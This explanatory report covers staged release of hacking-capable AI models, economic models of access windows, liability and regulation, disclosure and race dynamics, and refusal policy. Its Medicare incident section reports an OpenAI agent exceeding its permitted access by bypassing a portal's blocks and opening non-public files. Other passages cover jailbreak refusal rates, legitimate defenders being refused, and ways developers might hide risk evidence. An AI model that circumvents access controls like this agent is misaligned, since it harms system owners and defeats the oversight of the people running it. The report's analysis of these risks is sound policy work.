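Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use the model for defensive work on their own and open-source software. Anthropic also gave it to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic did not plan to release the model publicly. Mozilla reportedly used its early access to fix the 271 Firefox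 flaws. Landolt and colleagues estimate that this is about ten times the number found with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened access. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced Fable 5, a version for the public, on 9 June. Fable 5 blocks security work that could also help an attacker.

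Three days later, according to Red Hot Cyber, Anthropic suddenly suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The US government had ordered the suspension under its export controls. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval. Defenders can lose access to a hosted model overnight, but not to weights they have already downloaded.

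On 21 August Anthropic began letting corporate customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of direct access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the newest version still goes only to vetted users, although the price has fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the original.

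### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned the public about Astra while it was still developing the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

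OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first Critical model. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview had scored 57% when the US government tested it. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an attack. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a browser's protections and took full control of a well-protected operating system. All of these Astra results come from OpenAI.

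OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public soon, with safeguards against misuse, but to give its most advanced hacking capabilities only to a small group of testers. Approved defenders would get them later through the Daybreak Blue programme, though OpenAI gave no date. CyberScoop reports that Daybreak Blue already let defenders use an earlier model to look for flaws, study malicious software and check patches, and that Daybreak Red gave teams that simulate attacks a model with more training in exploiting flaws.

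Both developers therefore disclosed the hazard and restricted the capability. The warning helps people who cannot use the model. Within days of the Mythos announcement, the chair of the US Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks about it. Rivals and attackers also learn from a warning that such a model is possible, which Bostrom would call an idea hazard. That probably made little difference here, because other developers were already close. In June Anthropic expected many of them to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI had one in three months.

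### A race between patches and attacks

Landolt and colleagues treat the release of an AI model like Mythos Preview as a game in which the developer moves first. The developer can release the model to everyone at once, give it to the defender some weeks before the adversary, or withhold it from both. The defender and the adversary then compete for 48 weeks over one or more software flaws. Each week, each side can attempt one step on one flaw.

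The defender has to find the flaw and write, test and release a patch. Users then take nine weeks to install it. The adversary has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Once a patch is out, the adversary can also study it to write an exploit. An adversary with an exploit can attack every week. Each attack does one unit of damage, reduced by the share of users who have installed the patch.

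The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on the model. With Mythos Preview, either side has a 31% chance of finding the flaw in a given week. The adversary then has a 26% chance of writing an exploit each week, while the defender has a 31% chance of writing a patch and a 37% chance of testing it successfully. A step with probability κ takes 1/κ weeks on average, and releasing a finished patch always takes one week. The average times are therefore:

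- adversary: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks
- defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks

The table repeats this calculation for other models, including OpenAI's older GPT-4o. It covers one flaw and leaves out exploits that the adversary derives from a patch.

| Defender's model | Adversary's model | Weeks until the patch is out | Weeks until the exploit is ready | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
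| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 | Defender, by 4.6 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 | Adversary, by 1.5 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 | Adversary, by 3.1 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 13.2 | 7.1 | Adversary, by 6.1 weeks |

When both sides move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, both get faster, but the adversary's lead doubles. If only the defender gets the new model, the defender finishes first, so the gap in capability between the two sides matters more than the level they share. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defender's welfare (from −13.8 to −13.2). Giving Mythos Preview to the defender while the adversary still has Opus 4.6 raises welfare to −9.5 and lowers the attack frequency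 to 0.26.

The developer also loses something for every week it withholds the model from the public, a loss Landolt and colleagues set at 0.05 a week. To find the best policy, they solve the race backwards from the last week for each possible window and compare the results. With two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks. It improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate release, while the developer loses 1.2. If the developer withheld the model from both sides, it would lose 2.4 and create no gap between them.

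They then varied the estimated probabilities at random, with 150 draws for each of four model releases. Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of draws. For Mythos Preview, the figure was 95%, with a median window of 12 weeks.

### What the 95% depends on

In this game, the defender gets the new model immediately whether or not the adversary has to wait, so making the adversary wait can hardly hurt, apart from the assumed loss from delay. Each draw therefore mainly tests whether the benefit of waiting exceeds that loss. Nobody has measured the loss, and Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot be determined from public data. If it were above 0.145 a week, about three times the figure they assume, the 24-week window would be worse than immediate release, although a shorter one might still be better.

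Landolt and colleagues did not measure the probabilities either. They had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, play five security experts and estimate the probabilities from the results of hacking and programming tests. The five estimates probably share some mistakes because they all come from one model. The differences between them determined how widely the draws varied, so the draws likely understate the real uncertainty.

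The estimates also matter more than the length of the defender's task. With GPT-4o, the defender finishes first despite having more steps, because the panel gave it a better chance at most of them. With later models, the adversary finishes first because the panel thought that writing exploits had improved fastest, from a 4% chance of success each week to 26%. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tests AI systems on both exploiting and repairing the same vulnerable software, including flaws that are not yet public. Results like these could replace some of the panel's guesses, though they would not show how long a company takes to test a patch.

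The draws covered only one flaw, while real vendors may have hundreds to fix at once. Adding a second flaw lengthened the best window from 12 weeks to 24. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 possible flaws and 661 patches from its work on 65 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 458 of the patches. Some of the 1,885 may be false alarms, but maintainers cannot fix flaws as quickly as AI can report them.

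The game also lets the defender see exactly how far the adversary has got. Landolt and colleagues accept that this overstates the defender's strength, but argue that it does not affect the choice of policy because the benefit comes from the gap in capability. Their argument is plausible for whether to have a window, but less so for how long it should last, since a defender who cannot see what the adversary has found will fix some flaws in the wrong order.

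Finally, the analysis assumes that the adversary never gets the model early. If a leak on the first day would make the 24-week window useless, the window would still be worthwhile unless the chance of such a leak were above about 66%. But this estimate treats all defenders as one, and many real defenders have no early access. A defender who still has Opus 4.6 would be 6 weeks behind an adversary with a leaked copy of Mythos Preview, about twice as far behind as if everyone had the new model. A leak could leave excluded defenders worse off than a public release would.

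### What early access changed in practice

Mosk measured what happened after the Mythos Preview launch by comparing the twelve launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. They took no longer than before to fix reported flaws, so large companies seem to have coped with the extra work better than many volunteers could.

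Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm discloses two and a half times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share falls by 60%.

Still, publishing so many more flaws reassuringly does not seem to have given attackers more to exploit. Some of the benefit may come later, if attackers would eventually have found the flaws that the firms have now fixed. Mosk can see when a vendor released a fix but not when users installed it. Chinese firms also follow different disclosure rules, though he found no sign that those rules changed around the launch.

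### How much harm the defender should pay for

Early access helps little if defenders don't make the effort to use it. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) therefore considers together how long early access should last and what share of the harm a defender should have to pay for. In the paper's model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one to cause a breach. Early access gives the bank time to search before the attacker can start, and liability determines how hard the bank searches.

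Making the bank pay for all the harm may not be best, because an attacker who expects the bank to fix its flaws soon will hurry to find one first. This undoes part of what the bank's spending achieves.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a breach does 100 units of harm. A bank that has to pay for half of it spends 10 on defence, and the chance of a breach is 30%, so the total cost to society is 10 + 30 = 40. If the bank has to pay for all of it, it spends 18, which would cut the chance to 20% if the attacker did not react. But the attacker responds by hurrying, so the chance falls only to 26% and the total cost rises to 18 + 26 = 44. The bank has no reason to cut its spending back to 10, because if the attacker still hurried, the chance of a breach would be 35% and the bank's own cost would be 45.

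Now suppose the only effect of early access is that the bank can finish its repairs before the attacker can begin. The attacker can no longer hurry to strike before the repairs are done, so the bank's extra spending has its full benefit.

| Share of harm the bank pays | Early access | Bank spends | Chance of a breach | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 | 60% | 60 |
| Half | No | 10 | 30% | 40 |
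| All | No | 18 | 26% | 44 |
| Half | Yes | 10 | 30% | 40, plus the cost of delay |
| All | Yes | 18 | 20% | 38, plus the cost of delay |

With early access, full liability is better than half liability. But if keeping the model from everyone else causes a loss greater than 2, releasing the model immediately and making the bank pay for half the harm is better still.

Gans reaches similar conclusions in general. With a longer window, the best level of liability is the same or higher, and with a long enough window, full liability is best. If wide access to the model is very valuable, however, a shorter window with partial liability may be better. When AI makes searching more productive for both sides, staged access becomes worthwhile in more circumstances, but the window does not have to be longer. These results hold when the bank's initial exposure is small, which may not be true of a bank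 with decades of old code.

His model also includes the defender's incentive to try hard, which Landolt and colleagues leave out by assuming that the defender always tries as hard as it can. Software vendors often bear little of the harm when attackers exploit their products, as in the disclosure deadline example. A developer can give such a vendor early access to the model but can't make the vendor liable for that harm, which only a court or a legislature can do.

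### Who counts as a defender

A developer that restricts its model to defenders has to decide who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access:

| Level | What it allows | Who can apply | Maximum number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
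| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID. An outside testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as an accreditation or public credit for a flaw it found. Applicants for the two higher levels also have to confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires stronger protection against stolen logins.

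These checks can show who applicants are and how well they protect their accounts, but not what they intend to do. Professional testers write the same exploits as criminals, so whether an applicant has permission to attack a system matters more than their skills.

Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Anthropic excludes companies based in or controlled from China and Russia, though people elsewhere use Chinese equipment and need it to be secure. Independent researchers also had no access at first.

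Anthropic has answered part of this objection by letting individual researchers apply. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. Open-source patches also protect users in every country, but none of these steps fixes flaws in Chinese companies' own products.

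Excluding independent researchers seems to have done less damage than one might expect. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on the launch partners' and IBM's software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They stayed in the market and moved to code that the model had not yet searched.

### Smaller organisations, commercial motives and leaks

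In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. At the time, only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview. GARP, a risk managers' association, quoted the Federal Reserve's vice chair as saying that banks of all sizes were concerned about access to the model.

The best reply is that small organisations mostly run software that others maintain, so they benefit when a large vendor finds and fixes a flaw. They still have to install the patch, and nobody else will check software they wrote themselves. To help, Anthropic has a scanning service that gives customers the results without access to the model, and OpenAI has offered $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Subsidised access alone does not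 protect a small bank, though, because it also needs staff who can check what the model finds.

The developers also make money from defenders. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI considers sales of defensive security a critical source of revenue. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for the public also advertises how powerful it is. In the game, the developer loses something with every week of delay. But if selected customers paid enough for exclusive access, the developer would gain by making the window as long as possible. A developer that cared mainly about selling to the public would make it too short.

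Some of the developers' decisions cost them money, which counts in their favour. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model while giving partners free credits. Anthropic also cut the price later, which is hard to explain if it restricted access mainly to charge more. But free credits can attract paying customers, so the evidence is mixed. Independent tests, such as the UK institute's, let outsiders judge the danger without having to trust the developer's motives.

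The arrangement also depends on keeping the capability away from attackers. City AM's *Why Mythos could destroy Britain’s banking industry* mentions a report that members of a private online group got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's suppliers on the day of the launch. Each additional user or supplier could leak access, so including small organisations makes this problem worse.

OpenAI relies partly on training Astra to refuse forbidden requests for help with hacking. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving such help, compared with 59% for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice they are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to suspicious ones. Stricter refusals also hinder defenders.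 Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have had legitimate requests refused.

Anthropic's scanning service avoids some of this trade-off because customers cannot ask the model to write an exploit. But a list of flaws can itself help a customer attack code they do not own. Anyone can copy an open-source program and submit it as their own, so Anthropic still has to know something about its customers.

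## What AI developers tell governments and rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves who could use Mythos Preview and Astra. A government that wanted to make such decisions would have to get much of its information from the company it might restrict, because an AI developer usually knows more about its system than the government does. In Hanson's model, by contrast, drug regulators know more about a drug than the people who might take it.

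### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a developer and a regulator who disagree about how harmful a new AI system will be. Each user pays for the system, and each use may harm everyone else, for instance by making fraud easier. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, but the regulator cannot observe by how much. The model has two periods, and releasing the system to some users in the first may reveal the harm in time to withdraw the system in the second.

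Suppose each user values the system at 10 per period and the developer charges exactly that. The system either is harmless or causes an external harm of 40 per user in each period. The regulator thinks the chance of harm is 50%, so it expects a net loss of 10 per user. The developer thinks the chance is 10%, so it expects a net gain of 6.

Economists' usual remedy for external harm is a tax equal to the harm. If the developer has to pay for whatever harm occurs, it expects to pay 4 per user and releases the system to everyone. Even without the tax, it would do the same if its α were 1, because it honestly expects the release to do more good than harm. The tax corrects selfishness but not optimism about the risk. If the developer agreed that the chance was 50%, it would expect to pay 20, and the tax would stop it from releasing the system to everyone.

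The regulator could instead tax the harm that it expects, which is 20 per user until a test reveals more. This prevents a full release, but the developer will test the system on too many people. Suppose the chance that a test reveals the truth is the square root of the share of users who take part, so a test on a quarter of users succeeds half the time. The best share to test is then

share tested = (Λ / 2)²

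where Λ is the gain expected from a successful test divided by the loss expected on each test user. The regulator expects a gain of 5, because there is a 50% chance that the system proves harmless and is worth 10 in the second period. It expects a loss of 10 on each test user, so Λ is 0.5 and the best share is about 6%. The developer also loses 10 on each test user, because of the tax, but it is 90% confident that the system will prove harmless. Its Λ is 0.9, and it tests about 20% of users.

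A first-period tax of 28 would make this developer choose the right share. For a developer that put the chance of harm at 30%, the right tax would be 24. The regulator can't rely on developers to say what they believe, because they would all exaggerate their worry to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release an AI system to everyone or only to a limited number of test users. After a test, the regulator either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

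| Policy | Share of users in the first period | Gain per potential user over both periods, as the regulator expects it |
|---|---|---|
| No tax or limit | 100% | −20 |
| Tax on actual harm | 100% | −5 |
| Ban | 0% | 0 |
| Tax on expected harm | 20% | +0.2 |
| Limited test, then approval | 6% | +0.6 |

The limit works whatever the developer believes, because every optimistic developer wants at least as many test users as the regulator allows. If the regulator expected the benefit to exceed the harm, it would allow full release immediately.

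The rule depends on being able to reverse a release. A developer cannot take back published weights, for example, so a regulator could only allow or forbid their publication. The test also has to reveal harms that a wide release would cause. A small test might show that a system helps people commit fraud, but probably not that it would polarise a whole country.

A more basic problem is that Guerreiro and colleagues judge each policy by the regulator's beliefs, so their case for the rule depends on how accurate those beliefs are. In their example, if the developer's 10% were correct, immediate release would be worth 15 per potential user and the limited test only about 2.6. The test reveals nothing three times out of four, and the regulator then keeps a probably harmless system off the market.

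Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview as a real example of such a test. The example fits only partly, because Anthropic chose users who could fix software flaws, and no regulator was due to give approval afterward.

### When the developer really does know more

In this model, the developer's private information is its opinion about the risk, which may be wrong. A developer can also have private evidence, such as unpublished test results. Suppose its tests show a 90% chance of harm. A regulator that has not seen them and thinks the chance is 10% would approve the system. But a developer that had to pay for actual harm would expect to pay 36 per user and would keep the system off the market without telling anyone why. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that making developers pay for actual harm works well when they know much more than the regulator and the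 two sides otherwise mostly agree.

As with other products, liability works only if the developer can pay and courts can trace the harm to its system. If the most the developer can lose is its revenue of 10 per user, it expects to pay only 9, so it releases the system. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from the liability cover they sell to companies, which could leave victims of a large accident with little compensation. Requiring approval doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay, but the regulator has to see the evidence.

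According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the European Union leans towards approval and the United States towards liability. The EU's AI Act bans some uses and provides for *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies test systems under supervision before full release. The UK's financial regulator introduced sandboxes for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them.

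The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 also call for developers of the most advanced systems to assess their risks. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that both largely leave the method unspecified. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts disagree about which methods qualify. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each, but general-purpose AI systems have too many possible uses and failures for such a list.

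The method a developer uses to estimate the chance of harm can easily determine whether its system is approved. In the example, release is worthwhile if that chance is below 25%. Two honest developers with similar systems might use different methods and report 20% and 30%, and a regulator who accepted both figures without adjustment would approve only the first system.

### Who can act on the information

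What a disclosure achieves depends on who receives it:

| Who is told | What they can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Avoid the system, take precautions, press for new rules | Attackers and rivals learn the same facts |
| A regulator | Require tests, restrict the system, warn others | It may lack the legal power or the expertise to act |
| An outside evaluator | Check the developer's claims | It may see only what the developer shows it, and usually cannot stop a release |
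| The owner of an affected computer system | Repair the damage and look for other intrusions | It may not know that others are affected |
| Other developers | Look for the same fault in their own systems | They may speed up to catch a rival |

A developer can give different audiences different information about a hazard. It might give an evaluator the full results of a hacking test, tell the regulator how dangerous the system is, and tell the public which precautions to take. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, in which some audiences get more detail than others. Tiered disclosure limits the spread of information that could help people cause harm, but the public has to trust those who saw the details.

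### How evidence of risk gets lost

A developer can report to a regulator and still leave it badly informed. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to identify four types of practice that can hide risks. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Type of practice | What the company influences | How an AI developer might do it |
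|---|---|---|
| Information generation | What research people do, and how | Never test for a danger it would have to report |
| Information visibility | Who sees the results, inside and outside the company | Keep a bad result from an evaluator or from its own safety staff |
| Perceived credibility | How far others trust the evidence, and how they interpret it | Dismiss an outside test as unrealistic |
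| Acknowledgement | Whether it recognises the risk | Describe a repeated failure as a series of unrelated errors |

Like a manufacturer, an AI developer may say nothing about a hazard because it never tested for one, and a duty to disclose what it finds can make it less willing to test.

A company can also mislead people by publishing only some true results. Suppose a dangerous system passes a safety test 30% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times, the system has an 83% chance of passing at least once. People who see one pass and assume it was the only attempt will be much too confident that the system is safe. An evaluator who recorded every attempt would prevent this.

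Ezell and Bucknall discuss seven kinds of remedy. Better scientific oversight, outside risk assessments and compulsory experiments could improve the evidence. Weaker confidentiality protections and stronger whistleblower protections could help more people see it. The other two are changes to liability and immunity rules, and broader legal privileges.

Broader privileges might let a developer investigate an accident without creating evidence for people who want to sue it, much as US federal courts refuse to treat a product recall as evidence of fault. But they could also help the developer keep its findings secret, and weaker confidentiality protections are meant to prevent that. A compromise would be to require the developer to disclose what happened but let it keep private its internal discussion of who was to blame.

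The four types come mainly from what companies in other industries have done, so they don't show how often AI developers do the same.

### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent tried to get figures on public medical spending in Australia from an online portal that gives researchers statistics about Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal blocked some of the agent's requests and the agent bypassed the blocks. The agent then opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

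Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests that the incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said the incident happened during an internal evaluation, that its models "took actions we did not intend", and that it found no evidence that they had accessed patient records.

According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August, during a review of its agents' activity prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public two weeks later and criticised OpenAI for the delay.

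| Period | Length | Who apparently knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June until OpenAI's discovery in August | 44 to 74 days | Nobody |
| Discovery until 10 September | 10 to 40 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | OpenAI and Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 15 to 24 September | 9 days | Also the government's cybersecurity centre |

If OpenAI had told the government as soon as it found out, Services Australia could have secured the portal 10 to 40 days sooner. If another intruder was equally likely to use the same route on any day between the intrusion and the notice, immediate notice would have removed 12% to 48% of that risk. Investigators would also have had fresher records, and the government could have started moving the data off the old portal earlier, a step a minister requested only after the breach became public.

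The delay probably did little harm. The portal held statistics, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age. The agent's contact with three other Australian websites turned out to be normal. The delay could have done much more harm if the agent had reached patient records or left a way in for others.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the intrusion. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that period, and it might discourage a developer from reviewing its agents' past activity. A duty to monitor agents would do more to shorten it. If OpenAI had noticed what happened on 18 June within a day or so, it would have had at least a week or two to tighten its controls before the Hugging Face attack in July, although one small incident might not have persuaded it to do so.

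The government was slow too. It hadn't detected the intrusion itself, and Albanese said investigators would examine why. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra.

OpenAI had two things to disclose. The way into the portal was enabling information, which Services Australia needed to hear privately. The fact that an agent had worked around access controls was mainly warning information, useful to anyone who runs a website or develops agents. OpenAI could have published that warning without naming the portal. The warning would have been most valuable in June, because by August people already knew that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

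### Telling rivals how capable a model is

A warning about a fault can help other developers make their own systems safer. Telling them how capable a model is can make them either more or less careful, because they learn how far ahead or behind they are.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each starts with a capability x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and an upper limit. It then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety takes resources away from the race, so the state's performance is k = x − s. The first state wins with probability

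e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how much a small lead matters. The winner uses the technology. With probability s it succeeds, and otherwise there is a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η measures the enmity between them.

The table shows the chance of disaster when η is 0.9 and both states know each other's capability. It compares two states with equal capabilities to two whose capabilities differ by 1.

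| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.1 wins | Disaster risk, equal states | Disaster risk, states 1 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 57% | 26% | 9% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% | 4% |

When small leads hardly matter, neither state gains much by sacrificing safety, so both choose full safety. As small leads matter more, equally matched states sacrifice more safety to get ahead. When one state is far ahead, it can choose full safety and will probably still win. The remaining risk comes from the weaker state, which still sacrifices safety and occasionally wins.

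If capabilities are secret, states cannot react to the size of the gap between them, which makes close rivals safer and distant rivals more dangerous. In one example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with capabilities up to 1.44 and η at 0.9, openness is safer when m is below about 6, and secrecy is safer when m is higher.

In 2016, Armstrong and co-authors found that openness makes a race between bitter rivals more dangerous. They assumed that the state with the better performance always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this finding depends on that assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the range of capabilities matters. With η at 0.9 and capabilities spread from 0 to 2, the formulas for this case give a disaster risk of 38% with openness and 30% with secrecy. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the risks are 63% and 65%, so openness is slightly safer.

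States are at least as safe when none knows any state's capability, including its own, as when each knows only its own, because a state that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks. This is a problem for AI developers, since the tests that show whether a model is dangerous often also show how capable it is.

The risk is also greater if the loser's technology can cause a disaster. Each state then bears the burden of its own safety work but shares the benefit with its rival. If the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, η is 0.9, and neither state knows its own capability, the states choose up to 45% less safety than when only the winner's choice matters.

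Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Proof of the real numbers might have slowed the race. But the United States kept building after it learned it was ahead, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. This does not fit the idea that a country will slow down once it knows it has a large lead.

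AI developers may be in the kind of race where announcing capabilities is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be more decisive when a new technology builds on an existing one, as most new AI models do. The leading developers also seem close to each other, since OpenAI announced a Critical model within five months of the Mythos announcement. But a company that comes second can still sell its product, so η may be much lower for companies than for hostile states. If η were 0.3 and m were 6, two equal rivals would not cut safety. The same announcement could therefore do little harm among companies but make governments more reckless if they think AI will determine which of them is the stronger military power.

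A developer also has a reason to exaggerate its lead, as Khrushchev did, hoping that rivals will give up. An outside evaluator could make true claims more believable, and a regulator could collect results from every developer in confidence. But if the regulator published the gap between developers only when it was large enough to calm everyone, developers would soon learn that silence meant a close race. To avoid that, the regulator would have to commit in advance to always publish the gap or never publish it. It could still pass on warnings about faults, as long as they did not reveal who was ahead.

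## An AI assistant that can answer, refuse or answer in part

A developer that has released a model still has to decide what information it should give people. Users ask AI assistants about medicines, viruses and software flaws, and an assistant can answer in full, refuse, or answer in part. The assistant may have more information than the user about how dangerous an answer is, but it has less about why the user is asking. For example, a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can send the same question about a virus.

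The developer makes most of these decisions in advance, through training and written rules, so it is choosing a policy for everyone who sends a similar request. When an answer endangers only the user, refusing is paternalism. The cases below concern answers that could help a user harm other people.

### When refusal is better than a full answer

Let m be the share of people making a request who mean harm, b the benefit of a full answer to each of the others, and H the harm done by each harmful asker who gets one. If a share a of the harmful askers would have found the answer elsewhere, the assistant adds only (1 − a)H for each of them. Refusal is better than a full answer when m is above

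m* = b / (b + (1 − a)H)

The table sets b at 1.

| Harm per misuse | m* if the answer is not available elsewhere | m* if 90% of harmful askers would find it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

One harmful asker in a million is enough to justify refusing everyone the most dangerous answers, but the assistant should give the least dangerous ones even if several in every hundred askers mean harm.

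Legitimate users can look online too, so the frequent argument that an assistant may as well answer if the information is already there is only partly right. If 90% of legitimate users would also find the answer elsewhere, b falls by 90% and m* returns to the middle column. Availability favours answering only if harmful askers find the information more easily than legitimate ones, or if legitimate users still gain something from the assistant, such as saved time.

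A developer's threshold may differ from m*. In the middle row, a developer that counts the whole benefit to its customers but only a tenth of the harm to others will answer until m reaches about 1%, ten times the right level. A developer that fears blame for misuse and hears little from the people its model refuses will refuse too often.

### Leaving out the dangerous part

A partial answer might explain a danger and how to avoid it, but omit the quantities and steps needed to cause it. Suppose it gives legitimate users 60% of the benefit of a full answer and gives harmful users 5% of the help. If each misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as a full answer does good for a legitimate user, and harmful users cannot get the information elsewhere, the partial answer is better than either a full answer or a refusal when between about 0.04% and 1.2% of requesters are harmful. Such a range exists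 whenever the partial answer preserves a larger share of the benefit than of the harm.

OpenAI has trained models to give answers like this. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that the company's earlier models learned to judge the user's apparent intent and then either comply fully or refuse. Their responses depended too much on how a request sounded, so OpenAI's o3 model could refuse one request and fully answer another that asked for the same information.

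The newer method, *safe completion*, judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers a safer alternative. In the next stage of training, it earns a reward for each response:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A dangerous full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and earn 0.2. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.1, while a safe partial answer that scores 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6. But this formula doesn't make safety a strict limit, because a full answer that broke the rules slightly and scored 0.7 for safety would earn 0.7 and beat the partial answer.

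OpenAI also changed its test for unsafe answers from whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Applying the new test is close to estimating the size of (1 − a)H. If a user clearly states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse even information it would give to others.

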